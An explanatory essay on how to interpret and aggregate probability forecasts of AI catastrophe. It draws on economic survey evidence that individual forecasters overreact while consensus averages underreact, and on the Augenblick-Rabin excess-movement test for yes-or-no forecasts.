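# Aggregating Individually Jumpy Forecasts of Catastrophic AI Risk

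## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to react too much or too little?

Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster for a large part of humanity, usually by a stated year such as 2050 or 2100. No such disaster has happened yet, so forecasters have no past cases to count and must rely on judgment. Researchers collect forecasts from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Because individual answers differ enormously, most reports give an aggregate forecast, which is a single probability, often the median, that represents the whole group.

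Some groups answer such questions more than once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without either group materially changing the other's views. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth round of a standing survey panel. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, wants to track beliefs about these risks over time, much as the Survey of Professional Forecasters has tracked expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s (interview with Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

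Economists who study such surveys have found that individual forecasters tend to change their estimates too much when news arrives, while the average of all forecasters changes too little. If estimates of AI catastrophe behave the same way, a reader can't take either the individual swings or the stability of the average at face value.

### Probability, odds and evidence

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −3.89. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

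Odds are convenient because a forecaster can update them by multiplication. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen divided by the probability if it is not. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2% (the prior) and then reads a laboratory's test result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is going to happen as if it is not. Odds of 1 to 49 become 3 to 49, a probability of 3/52, or 5.8%. On the log-odds scale, the forecaster has added ln 3, about 1.10, and would add the log of the likelihood ratio for each further piece of independent evidence.

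The same test result would move a forecaster from 20% to 43%. That is a rise of 23 percentage points, compared with 4 for the other forecaster, but both have reacted equally strongly, and correctly. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of reaction when forecasters start far apart, as they do on AI risk.

Bayes' rule also implies that a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals the present one, which is called the martingale property. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives two worked cases. In the first, someone who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% considers a nearer-term question that has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%, so the expected estimate is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25%. In the second, a sceptic at 1% considers a question that would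 move the estimate to 3.37% on a yes and 0.41% on a no, and the weighted average is again 1%. A rational forecaster's estimate can still change a lot, but anyone who expects to be at 5% on average next year should already be at 5%.

### Scoring forecasts after the fact

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration alone shows little skill, since someone who always gives the long-run frequency will be calibrated without telling one case from another.

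The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the mean of (o − p)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% for every event gives a score of 0.25. Some authors double the score, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

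The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, however. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ in Brier score by only about 0.0001. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-chance questions scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is decent on the other questions gets a better score, about 0.1.

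Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score instead, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event occurs, a forecaster at 1% scores −4.6, a forecaster at 0.1% scores −6.9, and anyone who said zero scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset. The penalty is heavier only if the event occurs. If it does not, the first two forecasters differ by less than 0.01 on the logarithmic score too.

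### Three meanings of "jumpy"

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a woman, Abigail, who follows an American presidential election. Her probability of a Republican win starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78% after two shocking revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. Her estimates are jumpy in that they change a lot, but they don't necessarily change too much. For example, the step from 54% to 78% multiplies the odds by about three, which is the right update if the second revelation was about three times as likely in a world where the Republicans win as in one where they lose.

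Overreaction means revising further than the evidence justifies. Take again the forecaster at 2% whose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, and who should therefore move to 5.8%. A forecaster who hears the same result from two colleagues and counts it twice multiplies the odds by 9 and overreacts, moving to 15.5%. Over many such cases, the events will tend to happen less often than the revised forecasts imply. A forecaster who moves only to 3% has underreacted. The standard is more demanding for an average of several people's forecasts, which underreacts if it moves less than the group's combined evidence would justify.

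A person's estimate can also move from 2% on Monday to 4% a week later without the person having learned anything. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this noise and defines it as random variability unrelated to the outcome. In the paper's example, a forecaster must give the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads, and starts at 25%. After learning the result of the first toss, the forecaster moves to 50% if it was heads and to zero if it was tails, and all of that movement reflects information. A second forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first. This forecaster moves to 50% or zero just as often, but the movement is only noise. Because the two sets of forecasts vary equally widely, only the outcomes of many rounds can show which forecaster had relevant information.

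Noise is a particular worry with very small probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point to a long-known instability in which people give too much weight to a near-zero chance when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise ignore it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

### A panel that moves while its mean stands still

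The following five forecasters are invented. Each gives a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, and gives it again a year later.

| Forecaster | Old estimate | New estimate | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | +3 | 4.1 |
| B | 3% | 1% | −2 | 0.33 |
| C | 5% | 11% | +6 | 2.3 |
| D | 10% | 6% | −4 | 0.57 |
| E | 16% | 14% | −2 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 7.0% | 7.2% | +0.2 | |

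The typical member's forecast moved by 3.4 points, and the mean moved by 0.2. The table doesn't show whether the individuals overreacted or the mean moved too little, because several quite different years could have produced the same numbers. Perhaps nothing important happened and all five answered more or less at random, in which case they all moved too much and the mean correctly stayed almost unchanged. Or each of them may have learned something real, some of it alarming and some reassuring, and responded to it correctly. Or A and C may have found strong evidence of danger while the other three moved for no good reason. Then the group as a whole had good reason to be more worried, and a rise of 0.2 points was too small.

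Averaging smooths out jumpy forecasts by arithmetic alone. If people's random errors are independent, the error in an average of 25 people's forecasts is typically a fifth the size of one person's. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improved geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging dilutes a real insight that only one member has, just as it dilutes one member's mistake. So the table proves neither overreaction nor underreaction. Showing either requires knowing what evidence the forecasters had, or how a good number of similar questions turned out.

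### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A panel's forecasts are comparable only if everyone is forecasting the same event, and in this field the names of the events are easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of all living people within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. AI extinction is much narrower, and the 2022 tournament set the threshold at a human population below 5,000.

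The term "existential catastrophe" comes from philosophy. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside earlier ones. Extinction would qualify. So would a permanent tyranny under which billions of people go on living, though it would not be a catastrophe by the 10% standard. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would meet that standard without being existential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers equating the term with human extinction and finds at least two problems with that.

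A survey needs a more concrete criterion than "potential". Rosenberg and colleagues used either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million, in either case for at least a million years. This definition excludes many outcomes that Ord would call existential catastrophes.

How much two groups of forecasters disagree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In the figures Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, a sixfold difference. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%, only about a twofold difference. The contrast is starker among the participants Rosenberg and colleagues recruited. At the end of the project, the median worried participant gave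 a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. For a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the same two groups gave 40% and 30%.

Other surveys use similar words for far smaller events. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study in which "catastrophic" covers more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about an AI "harm event" with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which its median expert gives a 62% chance by 2050. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, so the forecasts depend on the assumed scenario as well as the threshold.

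The average of answers to different questions is not the probability of any particular event. Mixing questions can also make forecasters appear to change their minds when they have not. Someone who consistently puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of extinction at 1% will seem to have lowered their forecast by four points if they are asked about catastrophe in spring and extinction in autumn.

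### Why nobody can keep score in time

A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 resolves only once, and a no can't be confirmed until 2100. If the catastrophe is extinction, no one will be alive to record that it happened. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day how they did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock observe that the questions that most interest policymakers may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly have a debatable bearing on the long-run risk.

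Even waiting until 2100 would not settle much. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics in effect gave a 99.88% probability to there being no existential catastrophe by then, and the worried group gave 80%. If none occurs, the likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favour is 99.88/80, or about 1.25, which is weaker evidence than the single test result in the example above. We also cannot tell from one event what went wrong with a forecast. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias (a consistent lean in one direction) on a single event "difficult, arguably impossible".

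A forecaster's record on ordinary questions that have already resolved is useful, but it may not transfer to forecasts of catastrophic AI risk. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration on general questions did not carry over well to rare events, and notes that forecasting tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on improbable long-run risks.

Someone who has to plan around the five invented forecasters' estimates still needs a number. The mean of the new estimates is 7.2%, and the median is 6%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 5.3%. None of these calculations uses the old estimates, although comparing them with the new ones shows who moved, in which direction and how far. What single probability should a reader use, given both a panel's old estimates and its new ones?

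## How can individuals overreact while their average underreacts?

Forecasts of inflation, output and interest rates can be checked within a year or so, and some quarterly surveys have used the same questions for decades, with many forecasters taking part for several years. Economists can therefore compare thousands of forecast revisions with what happened afterwards, which nobody can yet do for AI catastrophe. They mostly study forecasts of quantities, such as next year's inflation rate. They call the mean of a survey's forecasts the consensus, whether or not the forecasters agree.

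### Regressing the error on the revision

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced the standard test in 2015. A researcher takes the revision (the new forecast minus the old one) and the later error (the outcome minus the new forecast) and fits a straight line through many such pairs:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + an unexplained remainder

For a rational forecaster the slope b should be zero, because the forecaster knows the size of the revision and would already have corrected any error that could be predicted from it. Suppose someone raises an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. If b is −0.2 and a is zero, inflation after such revisions averages 2.8%. The evidence justified a rise of only 0.8 points, so the forecaster overreacted. If b is instead +0.2, inflation averages 3.2% and the forecaster underreacted.

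*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the consensus and found a slope of 1.2 for US inflation. When the consensus forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to come in 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the consensus had made less than half of the necessary move. The average slope across 13 variables was about 0.7.

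Coibion and Gorodnichenko explain the average's underreaction without assuming that anyone is irrational. In their explanation, each forecaster has a different and imperfect view of the economy and updates on it correctly, but the average lags because nobody sees everything. If that is the whole explanation, the slope for individuals should be zero, and testing this requires each person's own forecasts.

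### Slopes for 22 series

Bordalo and colleagues ran the test both ways on two surveys. One was the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has about 40 anonymous contributors a quarter. The other was Blue Chip, which covers about 40 large financial institutions and publishes their names. Together they gave 22 series of forecasts, looking about a year ahead. The individual slope was negative in 14 of the 22, and significantly so (at the 5% level) in 8. The consensus slope was positive in 17, and significantly so in 9. Ten of the series show the range:

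| Series | Individual slope | Consensus slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | −0.22 | 0.56 |
| Industrial production | −0.16 | 0.71 |
| Housing starts | −0.23 | 0.40 |
| State and local government spending | −0.43 | 0.63 |
| GDP price inflation | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| Unemployment | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| BAA corporate bond rate | −0.29 | −0.18 |
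| Federal government spending | −0.59 | −0.43 |

Only the first four of the ten rows have the pattern in this section's title. But the consensus slope is higher than the individual slope in all 22 series, so averaging shifted the result towards underreaction even where both slopes are negative.

The individual slopes in the table pool everyone who answered, which can hide some overreaction. A permanent optimist keeps forecasting too high and revising down, and when outcomes fall below even the revised forecasts, the pattern looks like underreaction. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for a constant bias in each forecaster, the slope was negative in 16 series and significantly so in 12. They also ran a separate regression for each forecaster. For most variables, 20–30% of forecasters had a significantly negative slope and about 5% a significantly positive one. The rest had records too short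 or too noisy to tell. Half of the panelists contributed for 16 quarters or fewer.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, independently found the same split. For one-year inflation forecasts between 1970 and 2020, the consensus slope is 1.12 and the individual slope is −0.20. The individual effect is statistically clear, but revisions account for only about 2% of the variation in individual errors. It takes thousands of forecasts to see the tendency, and one person's large revision is weak evidence of how wrong that person now is.

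### Private evidence

A one-period model can produce both individual overreaction and average underreaction. Let x be the quantity people are forecasting, such as next year's inflation minus its usual level. Before any news arrives, everyone forecasts zero, and x has a variance of 1. Each forecaster then sees a private signal equal to x plus an error with a variance of 3. The errors are independent across forecasters.

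The signal is mostly error, so a rational forecaster gives it little weight. The correct weight is the variance of x divided by the variance of the whole signal, 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Someone who sees a signal of 2 should forecast 0.5. Suppose everyone reacts 50% too strongly, using a weight of 0.375. The same signal then produces a forecast of 0.75.

Because the old forecast was zero, the revision is simply the weight w times the signal. The regression slope is the covariance of error and revision divided by the variance of the revision, which for an individual works out as

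(w − 4w²) / 4w² = 0.25/w − 1.

With the rational weight of 0.25 the slope is zero. With 0.375 it is 0.667 − 1, or −1/3.

In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average signal is x itself and the average forecast is w times x. The average error is then (1 − w) times x, and the consensus slope is

(1 − w)/w = 0.625/0.375 = 1.67.

Every forecaster has overreacted, yet the average forecast has moved only 37.5% of the way to the truth. Each forecaster discounts their signal because it might be wrong, which is sensible for someone with only one signal. Averaging the forecasts removes most of the error in the individual signals, but it doesn't undo the discounting.

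If everyone had used the rational weight, the average would have moved only 25% of the way and the consensus slope would have been 3. An underreacting average is therefore not evidence that the individuals underreact or make any other mistake. Individual overreaction makes up for part of the average's shortfall. In this example, it raises the typical individual's mean squared error from 0.75 to 0.81 but cuts the average's from 0.56 to 0.39, so teaching every forecaster to update correctly would make the average less accurate.

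The average also underreacts in a small panel, though by less. Suppose that x is 1 and five people see signals of 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1. They overreact and forecast 1.125, −0.375, 0.75, 0 and 0.375, which average 0.375. A forecaster who had seen all five signals should have forecast 0.625.

When all signals are private, a large group's average overreacts only if people give their signals a weight above 1, which here is more than four times the correct weight.

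### Shared evidence

If everyone instead sees the same signal, which still equals x plus an error with a variance of 3, all the forecasters share that one error. Everything else stays the same, so each forecaster still gives the signal a weight of 0.375 and has a slope of −1/3. Their forecasts are identical, so the average also has a slope of −1/3. It overreacts exactly as much as the individuals do, and adding more forecasters doesn't reduce the overreaction.

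In practice people share some of their evidence and some of their mistakes. If part of the error in the signal is common to everyone and the rest is private, the same calculation gives these slopes for a large group:

| Share of the error variance common to everyone | Individual slope | Consensus slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| One third | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Five ninths | −0.33 | 0 |
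| Two thirds | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| All | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The individual column is the same in every case, so studying individuals alone can't show whether their average overreacts or underreacts, and the right correction depends on which it does. In the private case the average underreacts, so a reader who knows the setup should multiply the large group's average by about 2.7. This is the reasoning behind extremizing. In the shared case the average already overreacts, so the reader should multiply it by two thirds, which pulls it back towards the starting point. Extremizing would make the overreaction worse.

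Bordalo and colleagues prove a similar result for a many-period model. If a larger share of a fixed amount of information is public, the individual slope stays the same and the consensus slope falls. They use it to explain why the consensus slopes for long-term interest rates are close to zero: bond prices are visible to everyone, and they carry much of the relevant news. Forecasts of output or housing rely more on scattered information. In about three quarters of the quarters in their sample, fewer than 80% of forecasters revised nominal GDP in the same direction, which fits people attending to different news. (It would also fit people answering somewhat at random.)

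The mix of private and public evidence can also change over time. Bordalo and colleagues expect aggregate overreaction when news reaches everyone together, such as when a major innovation is introduced. One member of an AI risk panel may have run experiments that the others have not seen, while all of them have read about the latest model. Their average forecast could then underreact to the experiments and overreact to news of the model.

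### Why would individuals overreact?

The arithmetic above works for any cause of overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues favour a theory called diagnostic expectations, which builds on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge probability by how representative something seems. After an alarming inflation report, high inflation is more likely, but it also comes to mind more easily than its new probability warrants, so the forecaster raises their forecast too far. In the model, the new forecast is the old rational forecast plus (1 + θ) times the rational revision, where θ is zero for a rational person.

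For a quantity whose current level carries over from one period to the next by a fraction ρ, the individual slope in this model is

−θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²].

With ρ at zero and θ at 0.5, the formula gives a slope of −1/3, as in the one-period example. The slope moves closer to zero as ρ rises, so people should seem to overreact less when they forecast more persistent quantities. The surveys match this prediction, with a correlation of 0.49 between the individual slope and the persistence of the series.

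Bordalo and colleagues estimate θ at about 0.5, which means reactions 50% too strong, but the size of the individual bias is less well established than its direction. They estimated θ in three ways and got averages of 0.59, 0.42 and 0.5. The method that gave 0.59 excluded negative values from the start, so it could not have produced an estimate showing underreaction. The 0.42 depends on one series, federal government spending, where the estimate is 5.46 with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 27.9. The other 21 published estimates average about 0.15. In the one-period model, a typical individual slope of −0.2 would mean reactions 25% too strong.

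#### Overconfidence

People may simply overestimate how accurate their private information is. In the one-period example, someone who thinks the signal's error has a variance of 1.67 instead of 3 will use a weight of 0.375, and we could not tell that person from one with a θ of 0.5 by looking at the data. The same surveys also contain independent evidence of overconfidence. Broer and Kohlhas report that forecasters' 95% confidence intervals for inflation contain the outcome only 72–85% of the time, depending on the method of calculation.

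Bordalo and colleagues reply that ordinary overconfidence can't explain an average that overreacts, as the consensus forecast of federal government spending does. However much people trust a signal, they have no reason to give it a weight above 1, and overconfident people neglect public news in favour of private news.

#### Contests and reputations

Professional forecasters may have reasons to publish something other than their best guess. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, each has an incentive to move slightly further from the others' forecasts. A small move reduces accuracy only a little, and it means sharing the prize with fewer people if the forecast turns out right. Every contestant therefore gives extra weight to private information, which makes the individual slope negative. A poorly informed forecaster may also make bold revisions to appear well informed.

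Contributors to the Survey of Professional Forecasters overreact even though they are anonymous and have no prize to win. Fear of standing out keeps forecasts close to the consensus, which produces underreaction. When Bordalo and colleagues controlled for each person's earlier distance from the consensus, the individual slopes often became more negative.

#### Careless reporting

A forecaster who updates perfectly but makes random slips when reporting will also have a negative slope. Suppose that everyone in the private-signal example uses the rational weight of 0.25, but each reported number includes a random slip with a variance of 0.125. An upward slip increases the revision and lowers the error by the same amount. The rational forecasts have a variance of 0.25, so the slope is −0.125/(0.25 + 0.125) = −1/3, the same as if everyone had overreacted by 50%. In a large group the slips cancel,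 and the consensus slope is 3. Both slopes have the same signs as in the surveys, even though everyone weighs the evidence correctly.

Slips of that size would make up 14% of the mean squared error in the example. That share is plausible, since *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations* (Juodis and Kučinskas, 2023) attributes 10–30% of the mean squared error in professional forecasts to unsystematic mistakes.

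Bordalo and colleagues tested for this by pairing the error in a forecast for one quarter with the revision of the forecast for a later quarter. A slip in one number shouldn't affect the other, but the slopes stayed clearly negative, which answers the worry about typing errors and rounding. The test is less convincing against a passing mood, because someone who feels gloomy on the day of the survey may lower every forecast.

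#### Mixed reactions to public news

Broer and Kohlhas report the finding that is hardest to reconcile with any of these explanations. They tested whether public information available to forecasters when they answered predicted their errors. If the forecasters had used that information rationally, it would not have. The forecasters overreacted to the consensus from the previous survey and to recent inflation, but underreacted to changes in the exchange rate and in unemployment.

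Diagnostic expectations imply that forecasters overreact to all news. Contests, reputational concerns and simple overconfidence imply that they put too much weight on private information but, given that weight, use public information correctly. Random errors should be unrelated to public information. None of these explanations predicts a mixture of overreaction and underreaction.

Broer and Kohlhas explain it with a second kind of overconfidence, in which people also think that their information is better than other people's. Most published figures reflect what other people know and do. A forecaster who underrates those people will think such a figure is imprecise and give it too little weight. But the forecaster will also think that the figure responds only weakly to real changes, and so will read too much into any movement in it. Either effect can be the larger one, depending on the figure.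 Broer and Kohlhas find support in a survey of managers in New Zealand, whose answers imply that on average they think their own inflation forecasts are 45% more accurate than other people's.

A more basic objection, which Clements (2022) attributes to the economist Fuhrer in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, is that errors follow from the level of the new forecast rather than the size of the revision. Someone whose high forecasts are always too high will have a negative slope, because forecasts that have just gone up tend to be high. Fuhrer argues that people absorb news slowly. Bordalo and colleagues object that forecasters who smoothed their revisions this way would underreact when forecasting the current quarter, but the slopes for those forecasts are also negative. If the level causes the errors, extreme forecasts need to be moderated even when they haven't changed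 for years, whereas if the revision causes them, only recently revised forecasts need correcting.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Individuals underreact in some of the series. Individual slopes are positive for unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate in the table above, and also for the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate. Earlier research also found that stock analysts underreact when they forecast company earnings a year ahead. Some of the underreaction may come from how the test treats the series. Unemployment tends to build up for a while and then reverse, and when Bordalo and colleagues allowed for such reversals, they found overreaction for unemployment and short-term interest rates as well.

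Forecasts of near-term earnings still differ from other forecasts when the same analysts make both. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) used only analysts who forecast a company's earnings and its capital spending on the same day, between 2007 and 2025. These analysts underreacted on earnings and overreacted on capital spending, and their average forecast did the same in each case. Neither case shows the pattern in the macroeconomic surveys, where individuals overreact while their average underreacts.

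Banerjee and colleagues suggest that analysts like to believe their information is good, and indulge this belief more when being wrong hurts them less. Earnings come out quickly, and employers judge analysts by how well they forecast them. Capital spending figures come out later, and few people check who predicted them. Analysts also have a motive to stay near the consensus, which produces underreaction when scrutiny is strict. In the model, individuals overreact while the consensus underreacts when scrutiny is moderate, and both overreact when there is little scrutiny. This is only one possible explanation of the data, but it predicts the most overreaction where feedback is slow and hard to verify.

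The average forecast can overreact when it concerns something far enough in the future. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) used an index of expected long-term earnings growth for the companies in the S&P 500. Good news made the expectations too optimistic, and disappointing earnings and low stock returns followed.

Even for a single forecast target, expectations can move too little at first and overshoot later. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this pattern after the main shocks that drive the business cycle. They attribute it to scattered, noisy information combined with a habit of extending recent trends too far. A slope estimated from all periods together can hide both the early underreaction and the later overshooting.

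No single rule of underreaction fits all variables either. Under a theory called cognitive discounting, people should underreact to everything, and more so for the distant future. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) compared the theory with survey forecasts after a surprise in oil prices. It roughly matched the forecasts of household income but not of inflation.

### Do people overreact more to distant outcomes?

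Most of the evidence suggests that individuals do overreact. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) ran a large randomized experiment in which people forecast computer-generated series of numbers. The researchers controlled both the information and the process behind it, so they could measure overreaction directly. Participants reacted too strongly to the latest number, especially when they were forecasting further ahead or when the series had little persistence. Banerjee and colleagues also found more overreaction at longer horizons, up to five years, but they say the link with persistence does not hold for capital spending.

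Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, have the broadest data, with average forecasts of growth, inflation, consumption and investment for 89 countries, up to ten years ahead. They put every series on a common scale, so the sizes of their slopes aren't comparable with those above, but the signs have the same meaning. They also used the estimated biases to correct later forecasts, using only data available at the time.

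| Years ahead | Slope on the revision | Reduction in squared error from the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.16 | 2% |
| 1 | +0.04 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.06 | 18% |
| 3 | −0.06 | 16% |
| 4 | −0.08 | 16% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 16% |
| 6–10 | −0.21 | 22% |

The average underreacts for the current year and overreacts from two years on. The correction also used the level of the previous forecast, because unusually high or low forecasts tended to be too extreme. That tendency was also strongest at horizons of six to ten years, which somewhat supports Fuhrer's view that levels matter.

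Noise could produce part of this trend. If people answer more carelessly about the distant future, slopes will become more negative as the horizon lengthens, even if reactions to news stay the same. Halperin and Mazlish looked for signs of noise and found that disagreement among forecasters did not grow with the horizon. Independent errors would also tend to cancel in an average, but a mood shared by many forecasters would not, and it wouldn't show up as disagreement. Halperin and Mazlish have only averages to work from, so they can't check individual forecasts for a shared mood.

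The claim that the average moves too little rests mainly on forecasts about a year ahead, where people hold different pieces of evidence and soon learn how they did. Forecasts of AI catastrophe for 2050 or 2100 are more like the ten-year forecasts, which also have a long horizon and little feedback, and there the average itself tends to move too much. However, these data extend only to ten years and cover growth rates, not rare events. The regression also needs an outcome for every forecast, which isn't available for questions about catastrophe, so researchers who study yes-or-no events have developed a test based on how much a probability moves.

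## Do people who forecast yes-or-no events change their minds too much?

Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that needs only the forecasts. It works because a probability, unlike an inflation forecast, also shows how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who says 50% is as uncertain as possible about a yes-or-no event, and someone who says 2% is nearly sure it won't happen. Evidence that moves a rational person's estimate a lot should, on average, leave them more certain. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without getting closer to an answer is probably doing something wrong.

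### Movement and uncertainty

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in an estimate. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% and then to 40% has a movement of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate, so it is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0196 at 2%, and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Excess movement is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty.

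The proof takes a few lines. Let p be today's estimate and q tomorrow's. Excess movement for the day is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p today, and by the martingale property the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Summing over days gives the same result for any longer period. Uncertainty falls to zero once the answer is known, so expected movement over the whole life of a question is the initial p(1 − p), no matter how the evidence arrives.

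Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a forecaster who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both come up heads.

| Tosses | Estimates | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 | 3/16 | +2/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 | 3/16 | +2/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 | 3/16 | −2/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 | 3/16 | −2/16 |

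The four cases are equally likely, so movement averages 3/16, as it should for a forecaster who updates perfectly. But movement isn't 3/16 in any single case, so the test needs many questions.

Under the formula, excess movement is positive when estimates above 50% tend to fall and estimates below 50% tend to rise, so it measures drift towards the middle. If someone says 80% and their estimate a week later is 75% on average, the expected excess is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Revisions that start from exactly 50% always score zero, so the test can't detect mistakes in them.

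At least two habits produce such a drift. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster starts at 50%, receives 20 signals, each with a 75% chance of being right, and then learns the answer. Movement divided by uncertainty reduction is 1 for a rational forecaster and 1.27 for one who gives every signal 25% too much weight on the log-odds scale. The second habit, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, is to read each signal correctly but let some of the log-odds built up so far fade at every step. The ratio is then 1.14 if 5% fades and 1.66 if 15% fades.

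Overreacting to new signals and forgetting old ones call for opposite corrections, because overreaction makes a forecaster too confident and forgetting leaves them not confident enough. A calibration check may not reveal forgetting. Someone who remembers only the latest signal will keep forecasting 75% or 25% however many signals arrive, but will still look well calibrated because the outcome they favor happens 75% of the time.

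### Volunteers, gamblers and an algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters were volunteers. The organisers encouraged them to update and paid them for taking part, but not for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each person's series and compared the results with those from a betting market and a baseball website.

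| Source of the probabilities | Estimates | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 individuals, geopolitics | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Betfair prices, sports | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.046 |
| FanGraphs algorithm, baseball | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.931 |

The individuals moved 20% too much. The excess is more than four standard errors from zero, even after allowing for people reacting to the same news about the same event. Of the forecasters, 64% had positive excess movement. (Half is not necessarily the right benchmark, since a rational forecaster's excess is zero on average but needn't be positive half the time.)

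People who showed more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to show more in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 across all forecasters and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. A preference for volatile questions can't explain this, because a rational forecaster's excess movement averages zero on those questions too.

Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against one another, and the data cover prices during games. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small bets, the ratio fell from 1.046 to 1.012. The FanGraphs algorithm estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. Its probabilities move too little, possibly because the game has changed. If a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always wins, the algorithm stays at 90% until the game ends.

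Augenblick and Rabin say their results only hint that pooling many people's opinions, as Betfair does, removes excess movement. The Betfair gamblers also had money at stake and watched a score change minute by minute. The volunteers had neither advantage, so pooling may not explain the difference between the two groups.

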